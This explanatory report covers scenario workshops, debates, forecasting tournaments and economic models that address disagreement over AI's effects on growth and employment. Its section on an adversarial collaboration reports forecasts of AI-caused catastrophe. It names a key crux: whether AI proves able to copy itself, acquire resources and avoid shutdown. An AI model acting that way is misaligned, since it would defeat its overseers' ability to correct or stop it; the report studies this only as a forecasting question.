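| Better unemployment insurance | 11 | 11 | 22 |

Public services get the most votes overall, although most people think they are wrong for the slow future. Only unemployment insurance has a majority in both futures. Organisers who want policies that suit both should therefore count the votes for each future separately.

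Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) summarises the results without giving vote totals. These proposals drew more support than others:

| United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|
| taxes on AI-generated wealth, through capital gains and corporate taxes | open-source AI models trained on local data and in local languages |
| collective bargaining for more workers | worker protections and impact assessments when governments buy AI |
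| public services that don't depend on having a job | a say for workers in how companies develop and use AI |
| wider and more generous unemployment insurance | better data on how AI affects work |
| much more training through community colleges and apprenticeships | |

A second scenario can add to the reasoning behind a proposal. For public services, participants wanted to expand existing programmes, Medicare and Social Security, because there might be no time to build new ones in the fast future.

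Participants disagreed about much else. Everyone wanted to capture some of the wealth from AI, but they couldn't agree how, and the global groups were wary of loans to countries already deep in debt. The American groups generally favoured training in both futures, whereas the global groups tended to think it mattered most in the slow one. Some participants opposed government ownership stakes in leading AI companies. The global groups objected most strongly to pausing deployed AI agents to review their effects, because they thought it better to deal with the risks before release.

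Many participants also worried that their proposals might be too small for the fast future. The Windfall Trust was due to publish a fuller report on the scenarios in autumn 2026, and the Partnership on AI planned to turn the most promising proposals into recommendations by the end of the year.

### How a "no-regret" policy can cause the most regret

The participants' unease points to a general weakness of the method. The table below gives invented figures for the yearly net benefit of three policies, in billions of dollars, compared with doing nothing. In the last column, regret means how much worse a policy does than the best available one in the same future.

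| Policy | Slow future | Fast future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grants | +10 | +20 | 480 |
| A basic income, starting now | −100 | +500 | 110 |
| Income support that expands as jobs disappear | −5 | +400 | 100 |

Only the training grants beat doing nothing in both futures, which makes them the one no-regret policy on the list. They also have the largest regret, because they achieve 20 in the fast future when 500 was possible. A workshop that accepts only proposals with no drawback in any future will tend to select small ones. The expanding income support fails the test only because building the payment system costs 5 in a future that never needs it.

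The example also shows that forecasts still matter. If the only choices are training and a basic income, the basic income is better on average when the fast future has a chance of about 19% or more. The economist who gives it 10% should then choose training and the researcher who gives it 40% should choose the basic income, so they still disagree about policy because they disagree about AI. Adding the expanding support lets them agree, because it is the best of the three for anyone who puts the chance between about 4% and 49%.

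Policies that suit several futures can be very mild compared with the changes that severe scenarios describe. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, and GDP is growing by 15% a year. The "no-regret" strategies for businesses in the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) include "Start small, build fast, scale what works". This is probably sound advice in all four of the report's futures, but it is so general that it would also have been sound before AI existed.

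Some economists have also described bolder policies as no-regret. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) work out how different combinations of faster growth, inequality and job loss would affect American government debt. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, their no-regret policies include government purchases of shares and a limited programme for displaced workers, modelled on existing help for people who lose jobs to imports. Yet government stakes in AI companies were among the ideas that met resistance at the July workshop. Buying shares across the whole market is less contentious than buying into a few AI firms, but both make the state an owner, and some people object to that however AI develops.

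Google DeepMind's researchers look for policies that minimise regret across possible futures, rather than policies that carry no regret at all. Their paper *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 policies across scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends building on a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and shrinks as people earn more. If the full payment is $12,000 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and someone who earns $24,000 gets nothing. Spending rises automatically when people lose their jobs, so nobody has to decide which future has arrived. But an automated multi-agent system assessed the policies, so the ranking depends on how that system judges them. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in an essay also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies and include durability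 across scenarios among their criteria.

### Policies with a trigger

Another way to handle several futures is to agree in advance on what happens if a statistic crosses a threshold. An economist can support such a plan because she expects it to stay unused, and an AI researcher because he expects it to be needed. Anthropic has published a plan with three tiers, which the Windfall Trust summarises:

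| American unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| around 5%, as today | investment accounts for citizens that include shares in AI companies; insurance against lower pay in a new job; training grants |
| around 10%, as in a recession | automatic, longer-lasting unemployment insurance; retraining; help for the worst-hit sectors |
| above historical peaks | payments closer to a basic income; taxes on consumption, capital gains and AI use in place of taxes on labour |

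Anthropic also says it would support slowing AI development if workers lost jobs faster than the economy could adjust, provided the slowdown applied to every company.

The choice of statistic matters because the unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. If 59 of 100 adults work and 3 are looking for work, the rate is 3 ÷ 62 = 4.8%. If AI then replaces four of the workers and all four look for new jobs, the rate rises to 7 ÷ 62 = 11.3% and triggers the second tier. If all four give up looking, it rises only to 3 ÷ 58 = 5.2% and triggers nothing. The Windfall Trust makes this criticism and prefers hiring figures or the labour force participation rate. Its Peterson scenario has a similar problem, because someone whose hours fall from forty to fifteen still counts as employed.

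At the July workshop, some groups wanted triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. Germany's short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit, is some evidence against this, because it existed long before the 2008 financial crisis. The scheme pays part of workers' lost wages when firms cut hours instead of jobs. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) credits it with helping Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment. But Kurzarbeit keeps workers attached to jobs that will come back, and jobs that AI has taken over may not.

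The roadmap treats the two camps' forecasts as successive stages. In the first, AI resembles earlier technologies, and governments respond with wage insurance and better benefit systems. In the second, it replaces most labour, and governments turn to new taxes and public ownership of AI shares. Both camps can then be right at different times, but the roadmap assumes that the stages are far enough apart for governments to prepare. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want to start experimenting with shared capital ownership now, because spreading it widely would take decades. If the second stage arrives in 2030, a government that waited for the first to finish would have started too late to spread ownership widely in time.

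### Whose futures, and whose votes

Participants can only look for policies that suit the futures they receive. The British government's scenarios show how much this limits the answers. For the first set, developed in 2023 with over 70 experts, officials chose five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 2^5 = 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative. Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates them and makes job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what it does to employment. The five new scenarios can be arranged like this:

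| AI progress to 2030 | Milder effects on jobs | Severe effects on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| slows | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
| continues | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
| takes off | none | Take-Off |

In the middle row, the same pace of AI progress leads to a boom with many new jobs in one scenario and to widespread displacement in the other. This lets a policy team test a plan against disagreements about economics as well as about AI. The scenarios have no probabilities attached and assume no new action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes.

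The July workshop's two futures combine these questions, pairing fast AI progress with mass job losses and slow progress with milder harm. Neither would have fit the views of an economist who expects fast AI progress and plenty of work for people. Even the British set has no future in which AI advances quickly and employment holds up. Researchers have had this problem before with scenarios for cutting carbon emissions. Tyndall Centre's *UK energy experts call for wider range of plausible futures* raises the question of who sets the boundaries of such exercises and whose assumptions they contain.

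Who attends these workshops matters as much as which scenarios they use. Most of RAND's twelve participants already had ties to RAND or the Long Run Institute. At the July workshop, about a third of the guests came from industry and most of the others from unions and civil society groups. A proposal could in principle have won nearly two-thirds of the votes with none from industry, so it isn't surprising that more collective bargaining did well. The workshop's rules forbid attributing views to individuals, which helps people speak freely but also hides whether company staff and union representatives supported the same proposals. The published breakdown of guests has no category for universities, although the steering committee included academic experts. The votes are therefore better evidence of what AI companies and workers' representatives might accept than of agreement with academic economists.

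People can reach agreement more easily in smaller, more selective meetings. Perrigo (2025), in *In the Loop*, describes an invitation-only summit in Sweden in August 2025, where 18 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the OECD and other organisations produced four draft statements. One was that AI is likely to worsen inequality within countries. Many economists would agree, but the views of 18 people chosen for their interest in the subject don't show how many economists share this view.

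Several of these projects also involve the same people. The Windfall Trust organised two of the three Washington workshops. Deric Cheng, lead author of the report on Threshold 2030, wrote the AI Frontiers roadmap with Jacob Schaal, who writes the Windfall Trust's newsletter. The projects' lists of policies may overlap because those policies suit many futures, or because the same people keep proposing them.

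## Reviews, debates and adversarial collaboration

Reviews, debates and adversarial collaborations have opponents answer each other's arguments, whereas scenario workshops get economists and AI researchers to work together by setting their forecasts aside. The methods range from the loosest, in which an economist comments once on somebody's report, to the strictest, in which opponents spend two months learning to state each other's case while researchers record the opponents' forecasts.

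### Economists review the case for explosive growth

Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth began as a check on estimates by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy. She had put the chance that AI would make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. If economists had strong reasons to expect growth of around 3% for the rest of the century, her estimates had to be too high.

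Davidson found that history supports two different forecasts of economic growth. Growth has been steady for the past 150 years, which suggests it will stay steady. But over the past 10,000 years, it has sped up. The annual rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A simple curve that fits this longer record reaches infinity by 2047.

Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop. More people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI that could replace human workers might restore it, because a growing economy can build more AI systems. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

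By contrast, in the best survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. However, the survey showed them growth rates only for the 20th century and didn't mention advanced AI. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

Several academic economists commented on the report, and Open Philanthropy published reviews of it. Benjamin Jones wrote that the conclusion went against his intuitions, but acknowledged that he might be wrong. Dietrich Vollrath questioned whether there would be enough demand for the extra output, but accepted that AI might create new products that people want. Neither objection concerns the mathematics. Vollrath's is more useful because it is easier to answer than an intuition: researchers can look for evidence on what people buy as they get richer. Moll and Imas later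 built part of their case on the same point.

A review of this kind shows where an economist stops accepting the argument, but the exchange usually ends there. The reviewer doesn't have to say what would change his mind, and nobody asks him again later. The choice of reviewers also matters. Korinek, Growiec and Trammell reviewed drafts in depth, but all three already took the possibility of explosive growth seriously.

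### Clancy against Besiroglu

In a debate, each side at least has to reply to the other. In spring 2023 the economist Matt Clancy, then at Open Philanthropy, exchanged arguments with Besiroglu, then at MIT and Epoch AI. They published the exchange that June.

In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu first agreed on the question of whether growth would be at least ten times as fast as in the past century, for at least ten years, if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do. Besiroglu gave this a 65% chance and Clancy 10% to 20%. Besiroglu also thought such AI had about an 80% chance of arriving this century, but both growth estimates assume it has arrived, so the gap between them can't come from disagreement about whether it will.

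Clancy pointed out how large a change 20% annual growth would be. Ten years of it equals about 90 years of growth at 2%, and 90 years was long enough to go from covered wagons to rockets.

They disagreed about five main questions:

| Question | Clancy | Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|
| Are earlier accelerations a precedent? | only a weak one, since no sudden supply of intelligence caused them | yes, growth sped up after farming and again after the Industrial Revolution |
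| Will automation speed up? | it has been steady for a century, and growth has too | yes, because computing power can grow much faster than the number of engineers |
| Can research go faster? | crops, diseases and test rockets take their time | researchers can run many experiments at once and simulate others |
| Will regulation slow AI down? | yes, and democracies change their rules slowly | perhaps, but the profits from getting round the rules would be enormous |
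| How far can we trust growth models? | not far outside past experience | enough to make explosive growth a serious possibility |

On the second question, Clancy offered a small model in which steady automation produces steady growth. Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks involved in invention, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. But inventing also gets harder, so each task needs 1% more hours. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays at 2%. Besiroglu replied that a sceptic has to show either that AI will never do a large share of tasks, say a quarter, or that automation will take about a century. Clancy's argument needed only that automation be slow enough, and he thought "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow it sufficiently. No single bottleneck would be enough to prevent explosive growth, but together they might be.

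Besiroglu based his point about regulation partly on estimates that the cost of training a given AI model falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $10,000 ten years later (100 million × 0.4^10), and a government that wanted to restrict it would have to watch hobbyists as well as companies. Besiroglu also thought that AI might weaken democracy by removing most of the value of human labour and automating the suppression of protest, which could let the people who profit from AI shape the rules. Clancy objected that arguments like this one assume very powerful AI and then add theories about how it would affect politics.

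The fifth question affects all the others. Clancy said he was nervous about using economic models to predict a break with history, and connected this to doubts about AI itself. If intelligence is powerful enough to foresee a transformed economy, AI with far more of it could probably transform one. Otherwise, even much greater intelligence may achieve less than people expect.

It isn't clear that either Besiroglu or Clancy changed his mind. Besiroglu ended by saying that a probability between 25% and 75% balanced the conflicting evidence. That range includes his original 65%, so he may have been describing what he considered reasonable for anyone, or he may have become less sure. Clancy gave no new figure. He proposed that they meet again once GDP per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% growth and six at 20%.

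### A joint statement by people who aren't economists

Opponents can also write down what they agree on. In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, published a statement of common ground with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Kapoor and Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. None of the five is an academic economist, so their agreement is weak evidence of what economists would accept.

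They agreed that AI would soon master most existing tests but might still fail at mundane tasks, and that AI as capable as people at everything might not arrive this decade. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until then, but that AI this capable would not be one if it were built and deployed soon. They supported audits, more government expertise in AI, and wider use of AI in the economy, and opposed letting AI control critical systems.

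Much of this agreement is conditional. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect very capable AI soon, so they could accept that it would be abnormal if it did come soon. The statement also contains no growth forecast. All five expected AI to be at least as important as the internet, but the internet didn't raise growth for long, so an economist could agree with that line without changing her forecast. The statement is more informative about policy, where people with very different timelines named measures they would all support.

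### The 2022 persuasion tournament

None of these exchanges recorded opinions before and after in a way that would show a change. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in a tournament from June to October 2022, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts on dozens of questions about technology and catastrophe. Asterisk describes the 80 experts as AI experts, but the institute says they also included graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general.

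Participants saw each other's arguments and could earn rewards for clear explanations and for predicting the other group's forecasts. A superforecaster who expected the experts to answer 25% would do well to predict 25% for them, even if he thought the true probability was 5%. These rewards encouraged participants to understand the other group but gave them no reason to agree with it.

One question concerned the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Over months of shared arguments, the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median expert's was 25% at both the start and the end. The gap between the groups therefore widened slightly.

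The groups also disagreed about AI risk. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Critics suggested that participants had been too busy with other questions to take in the arguments about AI, or that too few of the experts could make the case for concern.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute tested those criticisms in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more demanding study, an adversarial collaboration. In this method, each side has to describe the other's views fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They described the study in *Roots of Disagreement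 on AI Risk*, and a later version appeared in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. Neither group was recruited as economists.

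The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, so their pay didn't depend on agreeing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with somebody from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The 33 most promising got forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four got about an hour.

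The sceptics' median forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues call this mild convergence, whereas Asterisk reports no convergence. Which description is right matters little, because much of the movement had nothing to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose slightly.

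The design also required more of the sceptics. They had to read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned participants got no equivalent course on the sceptics' case. A version for economists and AI policy experts would need to give each side readings and question sessions on the other's case.

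#### What they agreed on

Several forecasts show that the two groups differed less about AI than about what would follow from it. (The catastrophe row gives the final forecasts.)

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| People build such AI by 2100 but don't use it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
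| The world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The first and third rows resemble the finding of Karger and colleagues' later survey that the professions agree more about AI than about growth. But the dates in the two rows differ, so a sceptic who expects such AI in 2090 can consistently expect ordinary growth until 2070. The two groups' answers on growth did not overlap. The highest answer among the sceptics was 11.2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 15%.

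Participants disagreed about whether explosive growth would be a good sign. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some of the eight reasoned that if the economy was growing that fast, people must have learned to control very powerful AI.

#### Looking for a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much a crux would help by calculating how much two people would expect to still disagree once they knew the answer. The crux expected to bring the sides closest together was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

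Consider two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gave a catastrophe a 0.2% chance and Yael gave it 22.9%, so they were 22.7 points apart. If the evaluators found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, leaving them about 30.3 points apart. If the evaluators didn't find them, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would be 19.2 points. Between them, they gave a positive finding a chance of about 22%. The disagreement they should expect to have left is therefore

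0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

The best crux that 22 people found in two months would narrow the gap by a little over one point, or about 5%. That would come mainly from Yael becoming less worried if nothing happened by 2030. A positive finding would move the two further apart.

This was partly unavoidable. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect to become alarmed soon. If she thought there was more than a 10% chance that she would later raise her forecast to 1% or above, her forecast today should already exceed 0.1%. In a dispute about growth, with forecasts of 5% and 25%, resolving a crux has more room to change the forecasts.

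Near-term changes in GDP would have removed only about 0.1% of the disagreement about catastrophe, though they would presumably be more informative in a dispute about GDP.

### Do starting beliefs explain the stalemate?

Clancy returned to the subject in Asterisk in August 2026, observing that he and his opponents were still exchanging the arguments of 2023. He cites the tournament and the adversarial collaboration as evidence that this is normal. The article's headline is about technologists and economists, but the sceptics in both exercises were mainly superforecasters. According to its subheading, people had incentives to find common ground, but the known rewards were for explaining, predicting the other side and putting in hours.

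Clancy thinks people stay near their starting beliefs because the arguments are weak, and weak arguments shouldn't move anyone far. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces runaway growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, and readers have to decide which assumptions to believe. Their starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, hardly any of it about AI.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Under this theorem, two perfectly rational people can't disagree about the probability of a claim if they have the same starting beliefs and each knows the other's current probability and that both are rational. People who still disagree after a full exchange must therefore differ in their starting beliefs or fail to meet the theorem's other conditions, as real people usually do.

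The tournament's figures allow a rougher test. A rational person multiplies her odds by the strength of the evidence. Suppose an argument is three times as likely to look convincing in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't, so that hearing it should triple her odds. A superforecaster at 5% would go from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 3 to 19, or 14%. An expert at 25% would go from 1 to 3 to 3 to 3, or 50%. Both move up, but the expert's odds are about six times the superforecaster's before and after. If starting beliefs were the only difference between the groups, this ratio would stay the same however strong the arguments were.

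The ratio of the experts' odds to the superforecasters' odds roughly doubled, from 6 to 13, because the superforecasters halved their odds and the experts didn't change theirs. Different starting odds can't explain this increase, so the groups either paid attention to different evidence or drew different conclusions from the same evidence.

The adversarial collaboration supports the same conclusion. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. They disagreed about what counts as evidence. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and wanted demonstrations. The concerned participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new. The two sides also trusted different people. If leading AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, most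 concerned participants would become much less worried, but the median sceptic wouldn't change her forecast.

Clancy is therefore right if "starting beliefs" includes views about which methods and which people to trust. That makes the explanation more plausible but harder to test, because almost any lasting disagreement would fit it. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why the groups reason so differently, and mention training, personality and social incentives among the possible causes. In the tournament, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI. The collaboration's recruiters also looked for people with firm, well-argued views, who may be the hardest to persuade.

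Coey attributes economists' low forecasts largely to the weak-link argument. If he is right, a better model of bottlenecks could change their minds, even if they still think the world usually changes slowly. Neither exercise tested this, because neither was designed to recruit growth economists.

Researchers in other fields have had somewhat better experiences. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participating scholars said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars usually ran a study together, so they had new data to respond to, whereas experts who disagree about the economy of 2070 cannot run an experiment on it.

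Events can supply evidence that arguments can't. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters by about ten years and the experts by about five, which is some reason to give the experts more weight when the two groups next disagree about capabilities. The result has less bearing on growth, since an economist can expect AI to excel at mathematics and still expect bottlenecks elsewhere to limit growth.

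People may also be poor at predicting which events will change their forecasts. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts of catastrophe, but within the same two months, some of them lowered those forecasts substantially because policymakers had started to pay attention.

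## Shared models, indicators and bets

Two people can argue for years without saying exactly what they assume. Running a computer model requires a number for each assumption, so economists and AI researchers have built models that both groups can use. They have also proposed statistics that would show who is right, and a few people have bet money on one of these statistics.

### Inside GATE

Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in March 2025, along with a web page where anyone can change the settings and see new graphs. The paper *GATE* (2025) is meant to explain AI engineering to economists and economic constraints to AI researchers. The model is a loop from computing to automation to output and back to computing.

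It starts with spending on chips and research. One dollar's worth of AI hardware performs about 10^18 operations a year. Better chips raise that number, and better software gets more out of each operation. AI researchers call the combined result effective compute.

Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do. By default, the share is 10% at the start. It begins to rise once a model has the equivalent of about 10^30.5 operations behind it, and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. In between, each tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points:

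share of tasks = 10% + 90% × (powers of ten above 30.5) ÷ 6

At 10^33.5 operations, for example, AI can do 10% + 90% × 3/6 = 55% of tasks. The largest training run in early 2025 used about 10^25.7 operations. A model can do harder tasks if it uses more computing power while it works, and in GATE, this is equivalent to up to 2.5 extra powers of ten. With that full addition, training runs would still have to grow roughly 200-fold before the share starts to rise.

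"Digital workers" run on the computing power that training doesn't need. Replacing one person takes 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest, and a leading AI chip performs about 3 × 10^22 a year. One chip can therefore replace about 30 million people at the easiest tasks, but replacing one person at the hardest takes about 33 chips.

GATE then combines the work of people and digital workers with machines, buildings and land to calculate the output of the world economy. Tasks that still need people limit output. Finally, an imaginary planner divides the output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital in the way that makes people best off in the long run. The investment buys more effective compute, and the loop starts again.

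### What happens when a user changes a setting

An economist might doubt that automating 40% of tasks would achieve much, believing that displaced workers can't switch to other tasks and that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. GATE has a setting for each belief. The table uses GATE's formula to show the most labour the economy could have if digital workers did 40% of tasks in unlimited amounts, compared with 1 without automation.

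| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Displaced workers switch tasks | They can't switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (default) | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.17 (strictest setting) | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The economist's two changes reduce the largest possible gain from 270% to about 10%. An AI researcher who finds this too low can ask her which setting she is more confident in and what evidence she has for it. They can then look for studies of retraining instead of arguing about "bottlenecks" in general.

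Potlogea and Ho, who helped build GATE, ran the whole model with more cautious settings. They assumed that displaced workers couldn't switch tasks, that research spending had much lower returns, and that investors saw a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. With the cautious settings, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation. The changes to research returns and investors' beliefs also cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

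GATE changed the views of Potlogea and Ho, though both had worked on it. They had expected the extra obstacles to slow growth more, and came to think that explosive growth was possible in a wider range of cases.

### Why nobody should quote GATE's numbers

GATE's default settings give world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the size of OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

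In its documentation, Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future. It recommends using GATE to study general patterns and calls the numbers much less reliable. Some strange results are computing errors, so users should change a setting slightly and check whether the answer jumps. The model has more than forty parameters, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* says the optional extras can make it especially unstable.

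GATE also leaves out the robots that digital workers would need to replace people at physical tasks, as Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), points out. This makes the model's growth too fast, while leaving out progress in other technologies makes it too slow. GATE doesn't calculate wages or prices either, so it can't help much in a dispute about inequality.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin reviewed the GATE model on their podcast, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Before discussing it in detail, both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand, but Benzell thought it 90% likely that such a model would be useful for planning. They found the curve that links computing to automation arbitrary. They also objected that GATE uses the same elasticity for every pair of tasks, even trimming hedges and driving buses. From the AI side, *On not feeling the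 AGI* criticizes GATE for leaving out regulation, law and social resistance, which matter most if AI doesn't take off. All of these objections concern parts of the model that can be changed.

### Anthropic's five questions

In September 2026, Anthropic turned the paper by Korinek and colleagues into a web tool, *What will our economic future look like?*. GATE works out AI's abilities from investment, whereas users of the tool enter them directly. Users answer five questions: what tasks AI can do, how much people use it, how much it does by itself, how much more productive it makes people, and how long displaced workers take to find a new job. An economist who expects very capable AI but slow adoption can enter both assumptions.

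Anthropic also presents three ready-made scenarios for the United States in 2030. The shares of tasks and the unemployment figures come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The last row is GDP multiplied by the workers' share.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
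| Unemployment | little change | 4.6% | nearly 12% |
| Workers' share of GDP | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Workers' total income | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |

Workers would earn about $20.1 trillion in total without AI, and nearly the same in all three scenarios, because almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Two people who disagree about whether AI will add 2% or 32% to GDP could therefore agree about how much workers as a group will gain.

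The results for wages depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres. Anthropic reports that average wages rise in every scenario. But according to the website The State of AI, the technical paper also includes a run in which capital is half as easy to add. In that run, GDP in the extreme scenario is only 21.3% higher than without AI, and the average wage is 9.2% lower. Even in the substantial scenario, the average wage falls by 1.6%.

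Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu, Moll and Tonetti, commented on a draft. In response, Anthropic's team changed the model to let AI raise the returns to capital and to let wages in exposed jobs diverge from wages elsewhere. Other disagreements remain. Some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, some thought the modest one understated effects already visible, and more than one thought the team might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic didn't ask the reviewers to endorse its conclusions. Their comments improved the model, but nothing in the exchange shows that any of them changed a forecast.

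Anthropic asked nearly 11,000 Americans the five questions in August 2026. The typical answers imply GDP 10% higher than without AI and unemployment of around 5%. About one person in ten gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. Asking economists and AI policy experts the same questions would show which of the five the two groups disagree on most.

### Three tests of who is right

Testing whether an assumption is true requires data, because a model can only show what follows from it. In his May 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Anton Shenk traces the dispute to three assumptions and describes what each side should expect to see.

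| In dispute | If the sceptics are right | If a boom is coming | Data in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI do work where success is hard to judge? | pay falls for copywriters but holds up for nurses, teachers and tradespeople | pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining can explain | gaps not shrinking |
| Will institutions hold AI back? | adoption levels off where regulation and liability matter | adoption speeds up in health care and similar sectors | adoption below 10% in most sectors |
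| Can AI automate research? | research productivity keeps falling | results grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers | no rise in patents per researcher; drug approvals no faster |

Shenk judged that the sceptics were "winning on points". He added that this does little to test the forecasts of people who expect the boom later, since those forecasts are about where the trends are heading.

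Newer evidence is mixed. The Federal Reserve staff's mid-2026 analysis found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, which supports the sceptics on the second test. On the third test, the evidence has moved towards the other side. METR estimated in the autumn that AI's help with research accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Patents and drug trials may take years to reflect such changes.

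The test based on pay gaps could mislead. Suppose programmers earn $60 an hour, nurses $45 and copywriters $30. If AI cuts copywriters' pay to $15, the gap between them and nurses widens, and if it cuts programmers' pay to $45, their gap with nurses disappears. AI hasn't learned to do any nursing in either case. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay for knowledge work ends up 11.5% lower than it would be without AI while other pay rises, so gaps could shrink even though AI had taken over hardly any manual work. Nurses' own pay and hours as hospitals adopt AI would be more informative.

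Shenk also doesn't say how much the gaps must shrink, or by when, so each side can claim that the same statistic proves it right. The questions written at Threshold 2030 had dates, so somebody could eventually score them.

### What GDP can miss

GDP, the obvious statistic for settling a dispute about growth, responds slowly. The economist Diane Coyle, writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), calls it at best a lagging indicator of changes in the structure of an economy. The measured gains from steam power and electricity appeared late in official statistics and were surprisingly small.

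Some uses of AI also do little for GDP because they cancel out. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* gives the example of marketing. If two competitors both use AI to write better advertisements, neither may gain customers from the other, and consumers are no better off. GDP rightly excludes this kind of progress, but it also excludes real benefits that people get for free.

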